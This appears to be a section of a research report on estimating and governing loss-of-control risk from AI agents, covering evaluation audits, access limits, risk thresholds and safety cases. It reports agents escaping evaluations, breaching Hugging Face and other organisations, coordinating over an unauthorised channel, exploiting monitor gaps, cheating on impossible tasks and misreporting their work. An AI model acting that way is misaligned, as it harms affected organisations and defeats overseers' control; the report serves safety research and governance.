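Here a is the chance that the agent tries to go beyond its limits, and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. In one study, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3, or 12%. Counting only successes would make the second model look much better behaved, although it tried at least as often and probably just faced stronger safeguards. These rates are per run, so they don't give the hazard of a single attempt.

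To estimate hazards, a researcher needs a record of every step. Bouke looked for this information in 102 evaluations of AI agents published between January 2025 and September 2026.

| Information | Evaluations that provide it |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step records | 20 fully, 6 partly |
| Safe stopping as an outcome of its own | 26 fully, 11 partly |
| Blocked attempts, separate from successful ones | 11 fully, 12 partly |
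| Running out of attempts, separate from failing | 10 fully, 10 partly |
| Everything the full estimate needs | None |

Seventy-nine of the evaluations treat a run that reached its limit as an ordinary failure. This distorts the estimate, because the agent might have broken out, or stopped, at the next attempt. They also count attempts in 17 different units, from tool calls to minutes.

Even a record of whether a model stopped can be misleading if it logs only final outcomes. During a cybersecurity test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration error kept the command from working. It made seven more attempts to give up, but such a record would show only that it never stopped.

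The hazard also depends on the kind of task. In the evaluation that led to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. By Bouke's calculation, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. An average breach rate therefore depends heavily on how many impossible tasks a test contains. On one benchmark of contradictory programming tasks, letting GPT-5 flag a task for a person cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%.

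The audit has its own weaknesses. Bouke wrote the questions to fit their own model, and a second coder often disagreed about details such as what counted as an attempt. The audit also covers only what researchers published. Companies may well have the step-by-step logs. If so, releasing them would cost much less than running the tests again.

### What would validate a combined measure?

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes predictive validity as a test of whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. Nobody can check a score against severe losses of control, so researchers would have to test whether a combined measure predicts the smaller violations that happen often enough to be counted.

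Designers of a combined measure should fix its formula and publish predictions before they see the results, then test it on models they didn't use to design it. Other people should write the test cases, which shouldn't tell the agent to misbehave. A different model should judge the results, and people should check a sample of the cases it labels safe. The measure should also be more accurate than simpler forecasts based on capability alone, the sum of the three factors instead of their product, or the previous model version's failure rate. OpenAI's experience with replayed conversations suggests that the last of these could be hard to beat.

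Besides producing a correct ranking, a risk model has to predict the hazard for a stated agent, environment and unit of exposure, and its predictions have to match the observed number of breaches. If the measure assigns a 2% hazard to each of 1,000 attempts, there should be about 20 breaches. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) warns that small changes to prompts, software or token budgets can reverse a reported result, so this check has to cover several set-ups. Changing one factor at a time would test whether the model combines the factors correctly. For example, if halving the environment's permissiveness halves the number of breaches in some settings but doesn't change it in others, a simple product of the factors is the wrong formula.

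Adding more models would narrow the uncertainty only slowly. Even with 50 independent models, a correlation of 0.84 would have an interval from about 0.73 to 0.91, and there are fewer than 50 independent developers of frontier models. It would be more practical to predict how the breach rate changes from one version of a model to the next, which is also closer to the decision a company has to make.

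A validated score could also stop being valid. Once it affects which models a company may release, developers have a reason to train on its tasks, which can lower the score without reducing breaches. Researchers would have to repeat the validation with new tasks, on models trained after the old tasks became public.

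## Which parameters stay unmeasured until a system is in use, and how are decisions made without them?

Several parameters of a risk model describe the world around the agent, and no test of the agent can measure them, however realistic the test or well validated its score.

Human response time is one parameter that stays unmeasured until a system is in use. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model reached the internet from a training run that should have been offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Tests might have shown how readily the model would look for a way out, but the delay depends on who is on duty, how they read the alert and how disruptive they think stopping the run would be. Drills can give a company a rough figure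 for its own staff, but they reveal much less about how governments, rival companies and the public would react to a serious escape.

A developer also doesn't know how many copies of a system its customers will run, or what they will connect the copies to. If the invented company's agent attempts an escape once in 50 million jobs, a million jobs a year would produce one attempt every 50 years on average. A billion jobs would produce 20 a year, although the agent's propensity hasn't changed.

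Failures can also interact. A hundred connected systems form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so testing each system alone reveals little about how they interact. Stix and colleagues expect malfunctions to spread fastest in complex settings that leave people little time to respond, such as power grids and military operations. They recommend looking for possible cascades in advance, but people can only check the connections they know about.

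The last of these parameters is the chance that a partial loss of control becomes permanent. Every test ends when the testers stop it, so no test can produce a permanent loss. Stix and colleagues add that loss of control may happen gradually and without people noticing, and that even afterwards they might not be able to tell when it happened.

### Could theory fill the gap?

A good enough theoretical model might provide information that observation can't. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines what such a model would have to contain. The paper considers the hypothesis that almost any goal people could specify would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme, but takes no position on whether this is true.

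The argument they examine has four premises. People will specify their values imperfectly. An AI with a misspecified goal will have reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource. Enough disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their environment. Restrictions on the AI will fail if it is powerful enough.

A model can test this argument only if it can represent each premise. Kovarik and colleagues compare the problem to a dispute over whether a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. Even a crude diagram might settle that dispute, but only if it shows the Moon moving. They use this reasoning to derive five conditions for an informative model of extinction risk. The last column of the table applies their reasoning to a smaller catastrophe, such as an agent that disables a company's network for weeks.

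| Condition | Example that fails it | Needed for the smaller catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| The model is a serious attempt to represent the real thing | Chess as a model of a medieval war | Yes |
| Concepts that matter to people, such as harm, are not basic elements of the model | An agent with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" | Partly, since the model can count hours of downtime directly |
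| The agent can change or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference site full of inert objects | Only for the systems it can reach |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction | A racing game in which a boat can crash | No |
| At least one way around restrictions exists | A model of Earth built inside the game Minecraft | Yes |

Under the fifth condition, the agent may be able to get around restrictions by working through people or other systems that react flexibly, copying itself, tampering with restrictions that are part of its surroundings, or exploiting something its designer didn't know about.

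Each condition makes the model harder to analyse. A world of only 100 parts, each either intact or dismantled, has about 10³⁰ possible states. Adding people who react flexibly requires a theory of how they behave. A rigorous result would need a sixth property, that experts can find a strategy for each goal and prove it is near-optimal. Simple decision problems have this property, including the shutdown example used to explain Turner's theorem, but that example includes shutdown as a basic element and gives the agent nothing to dismantle. The real world meets all five conditions but lacks the sixth property, because nobody can find strategies for it and prove they are near-optimal.

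Experiments are the alternative, but they may require researchers to build increasingly powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the danger is real. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk of extinction from AI.

Kovarik and colleagues present this as a possibility, and it should be treated as one. They argue that each condition seems to add complexity, but they don't prove that every model meeting all five is intractable. Researchers could also run agents in a world they can't solve and observe what happens, which Kovarik and colleagues accept as useful evidence. The argument also assumes arbitrarily powerful AI, so it leaves out how powerful an AI would have to be to pose the risk, which a risk model needs to include.

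The argument is much weaker for smaller catastrophes. Murray and colleagues could model ransomware without meeting the hardest conditions, because criminals, victims and losses leave records. For an agent that attacks a company's network, researchers can build a copy of the network and run the agent in it. They still have to meet the condition about restrictions, which many tests don't. A real agent's restrictions are part of the environment it acts on, but designers of sealed tests usually treat the test's restrictions as outside the exercise and any use of a bug in them as illegitimate.

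Kovarik and colleagues also allow that splitting the question into independent sub-problems could produce informative results with manageable models. This is reasonable for an incident that people contain. When the incident might become permanent, it stops working because the sub-problems are no longer independent: the outcome depends on how the agent, other AI systems and institutions react to one another. Kovarik and colleagues' argument therefore applies most strongly to the last steps of a risk model, such as disempowerment in Carlsmith's chain and irreversible harm in the invented company's table.

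### Which parameters can a developer set?

Stix and colleagues similarly point out that researchers don't agree on which capabilities and propensities loss of control requires, how to divide them into smaller abilities, at what level each becomes dangerous, or how several of them combine. They propose that companies decide what a system is allowed to do and where, which doesn't require settling these questions.

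Stix and colleagues group these decisions under deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is a system's task and environment. In the military, an AI that transliterates old documents poses a different risk from one in an active targeting system. An affordance is a resource or opportunity to act, such as internet access, and a permission is the authorisation to use it in a particular way. For example, an agent might have access to a social media site and permission to read posts but not to publish them. They advise giving a system only the affordances and permissions its task needs, and would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

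Restricting an agent's access lets a company limit the number of opportunities for harm in a risk model, rather than having to estimate it. Suppose only 10,000 of the invented company's million yearly jobs need the credentials that would let its agent copy itself out. If the company withholds those credentials from the other jobs, the number of opportunities falls a hundredfold. The company still doesn't know how likely the agent is to take an opportunity, but it knows roughly how much the limit has reduced the risk.

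That holds only if the limit works. If 1% of the restricted jobs get the credentials by mistake, they add 9,900 opportunities, and the reduction is about fiftyfold instead of a hundredfold. The average is the same if there is a 1% chance each year that one wrong setting gives the credentials to every job, but the company would then face 10,000 opportunities in most years and a million in a year when that happens. A spot check of a few hundred jobs could reveal scattered mistakes, but it wouldn't help estimate the chance of the wrong setting if done in a year without one.

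### Did the limits hold in 2026?

In 2026, limits of this kind failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* recounts that in July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to Hugging Face's systems. An investigation by METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation scored them.

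Earlier tests of single agents could not have revealed this coordination, because it required many copies running at once and a channel between them. The incident also showed how long a company can take to notice what its agents have done. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

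At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The weakness here was different, because people had set the incorrect parameter themselves. A misconfigured test gives a model more access than the test's designers intended, and the mistake can apparently go unnoticed for months.

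The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that later reviews by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. A risk model with a fixed probability of non-detection would have been wrong until that vulnerability was patched. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

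OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. We can't turn that number into a rate without knowing how many opportunities the agents had. Still, it shows that such activity was much more widespread than the two or three best-known cases suggest.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a sealed environment) alone. OpenAI now considers training without live internet access the responsible approach, and it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their restricted environments. Before training resumed, these teams found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. This exercise measures containment directly, but only against existing models, and a stronger model may find a flaw they missed.

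Companies can also set part of the response time themselves. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes a new control room from which OpenAI can halt research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An agent that acts once every ten seconds would take about 900 actions in two and a half hours, but only three or four in 35 seconds. The 35 seconds don't include the wait before someone gives the order. To shorten that wait, OpenAI has proposed that training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Neither measure helps if the monitoring never raises an alert.

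### Do limits survive commercial pressure?

Stix and colleagues expect companies and governments to loosen such limits over time, because a more capable agent is more useful with more access and anyone who withholds access risks falling behind a competitor. Future systems might also persuade people to grant access or get around the restrictions themselves.

The result would be what Stix and colleagues call a state of vulnerability, in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary fault. For example, a fault in GPT-2 and GPT-3 made them respond to a question about a rare string of characters by explaining the word "distribute". Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control, because nobody can guarantee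 that faults will never happen.

Their conclusion depends heavily on the word "eventually". A 1% yearly chance adds up to about 63% over a century, but a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 adds up to only 1%. They give no rate, and most faults are as harmless as the one with the rare string. The conclusion is also partly true by definition, since a state of vulnerability is one in which a trigger is enough. It is easier to defend their more modest point that limits tend to erode.

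The evidence from 2026 is mixed. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, which hurt its competitive position, and then resumed under tighter restrictions. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. So companies can accept some commercial cost. But OpenAI restricts models most during training, when they are least useful. It gives the models its employees use wider access, including to the internet, the company's code and its internal systems.

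OpenAI doubts that one company can sustain caution on its own. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the cost of its pause as a reason for industry-wide standards. Under its proposal of 30 November, developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing agreed capability levels. The first level would focus on whether they can reliably monitor a model.

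OpenAI suggests defining the levels by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. A common limit would need a better measure, since this one gives competitors little reason to trust one another's figures.

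Limits can also weaken without anyone deciding to abandon them. If the number of jobs with dangerous credentials grew by 20% a month, that growth would cancel the invented company's hundredfold reduction in just over two years. Modelers should therefore treat a chosen limit as valid only for a stated period, and someone should regularly count the jobs with each kind of access.

### Should decisions depend on risk or capability?

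Limits on access do not settle whether a company should train or release a particular model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold for such decisions:

- A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations.
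- A capability threshold is a level of ability above which the company must add safety measures.
- A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm.

Training compute is easy to measure but a poor proxy for risk, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for closer examination. People care about the risk itself, but it is the hardest to estimate.

Other industries do set risk thresholds. British nuclear rules treat a risk as unacceptable if a plant has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing a given member of the public, and as broadly acceptable if that chance is below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Across industries and countries, the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in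 100 billion.

Setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It also makes it possible to compare dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But it gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes this easy. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

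The invented company can show how this works. Suppose it will accept a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. Its values for unprompted use, non-detection and irreversible harm multiply to 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.0004. The capability threshold is then

0.0001 / 0.0004 = 25%

The company must add safeguards if the agent can copy itself out in more than 25% of attempts, and its agent succeeds in 50%. But the 0.1 probability of irreversible harm was a guess. If the true value is 1, the threshold should be 2.5%. If it is 0.01, even an agent that always succeeds would stay within the accepted risk. A capability threshold lets the company base its final decision on a measurement, but where the threshold should be still depends on the unmeasured parameter.

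Companies' thresholds also differ in what they measure. Stix and colleagues compare two thresholds for AI that does AI research. Anthropic's was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while one of Google DeepMind's was whether AI had already substantially accelerated progress. A company can apply the second only after a model is in use, and the same is true of Anthropic's test for a twofold acceleration.

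### What if nobody can rule a danger out?

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A Critical model could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards while developing it.

A test may not show which side of a threshold a model is on. If the threshold is a 10% success rate and a model fails all 20 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still about 14%. A precautionary rule would treat the model as above the threshold until testers saw 29 failures in a row. This puts the burden of proof on those who say the model is safe, and gives the company a reason to pay for better tests.

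OpenAI took this approach with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, describes preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By early September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met it. By acting on the early, uncertain evidence, the company gained several weeks to strengthen its controls. It still released Astra in September, but restricted access to the model's strongest hacking abilities.

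Precaution of this kind works only where a threshold exists. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI formally tracks a danger only if it is measurable and meets several other criteria. Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities qualified. The abilities closest to loss of control, which are long-range autonomy, sandbagging, self-replication and undermining safeguards, did not, so OpenAI studies them without setting the same binding thresholds. A numerical threshold needs a measurable quantity, but the lack of a good test is a poor reason to require fewer precautions.

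The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI avoids this gap by listing loss of control as a systemic risk that covered companies must assess and mitigate. OpenAI's *frontier governance framework* applies the company's systemic risk process to models it has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal models that might circumvent oversight. The Code requires companies to examine the question but doesn't give them a validated way to answer it. As Stix and colleagues note, the Code's definition doesn't necessarily require the loss of control to be irreversible. A company could therefore comply by assessing mainly incidents that people can contain, and learn little about whether a loss of control would be permanent.

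### Safety cases and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision

A safety case can include parameters that have no reliable estimate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The invented company's case might combine its agent's test results, the list of jobs with credentials, records of response drills and an explicit assumption about irreversible harm. A reviewer could reject the case because the assumption is weak, even if every measurement is sound.

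On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because models behave in new and unexpected ways at each capability level, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

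Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the case and for how any incident is handled, including in their performance reviews. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the technical proposals, such as tamper-proof records of what agents do and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before training has to stop. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment, where the number of copies and what they can access matter most.

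The vetoes are an improvement on a single decision-maker, but everyone who holds one works for the company. A safety case can also become a defense of a decision that managers have already made. Outside reviewers with access to the evidence would guard against that better than more signatures from employees.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on the same day, shows that internal tests can stop a release without any estimate of catastrophic risk. The company had planned to release the model in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

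The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Training an agent to overcome obstacles may also train it to bypass limits, so the problem was partly a side effect of the persistence customers want. This makes OpenAI's decision to hold the model back more impressive.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is practical because any bias that affects both results equally cancels out. But the comparison can't show whether the predecessor was safe enough, and GPT-6 Astra had itself carried out unrequested attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. The comparison also doesn't account for growth in use. If a new version misbehaves half as often per job but customers give it ten times as many jobs, the expected number of incidents rises fivefold.

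In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI with taking its duty seriously but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. They add that companies know most about a model's abilities and use, while governments know more about attackers and society's weak points. Neither could estimate the whole risk alone, so leaving the decision entirely to the company is also hard to justify in practice.

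### Can expert estimates stand in for measurements?

When a parameter has no data, the obvious substitute is specialists' estimates. The main argument for using them is that the release decision has to be made anyway. A company that releases a model accepts some probability of irreversible harm, whether or not anyone has estimated it, and a written estimate at least gives critics something to challenge. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about separate events in a scenario, so that no single person can push the overall estimate towards a convenient answer.

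But they also regard expert judgement as less reliable than data from past incidents, especially for rare, extreme events and for dangers nobody has thought of. The forecasts give little reason for confidence, since Carlsmith's reviewers differed by a factor of almost four million on the total risk. When experts disagree this much, the estimate depends largely on which ones are chosen.

Even with trends to study, experts disagree widely about when very capable AI will arrive. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence around 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The survey counted AI as general only if it outperformed nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human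 involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%. These are different events, so the forecasts don't strictly contradict each other. But using 2050 instead of 2028 in a risk model would add about two decades to the time defenders have to prepare.

Expert estimates are more useful when the question is narrow enough for approximate answers to settle it. The first three rows of the invented company's table multiply to 0.002, so the company meets a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 only if the chance of irreversible harm after an undetected escape is below 5%. The company can ask its experts whether they think that chance is above or below 5%, and why. Estimates of 20% and 60% differ by a factor of three, but either would lead the company to add safeguards. If the estimates are 1% and 20%, they don't settle the question, and the company should tighten the agent's access until the decision no longer depends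 on which expert is right. Cutting the number of opportunities to a twentieth would keep the risk within the limit even if irreversible harm were certain after an undetected escape.
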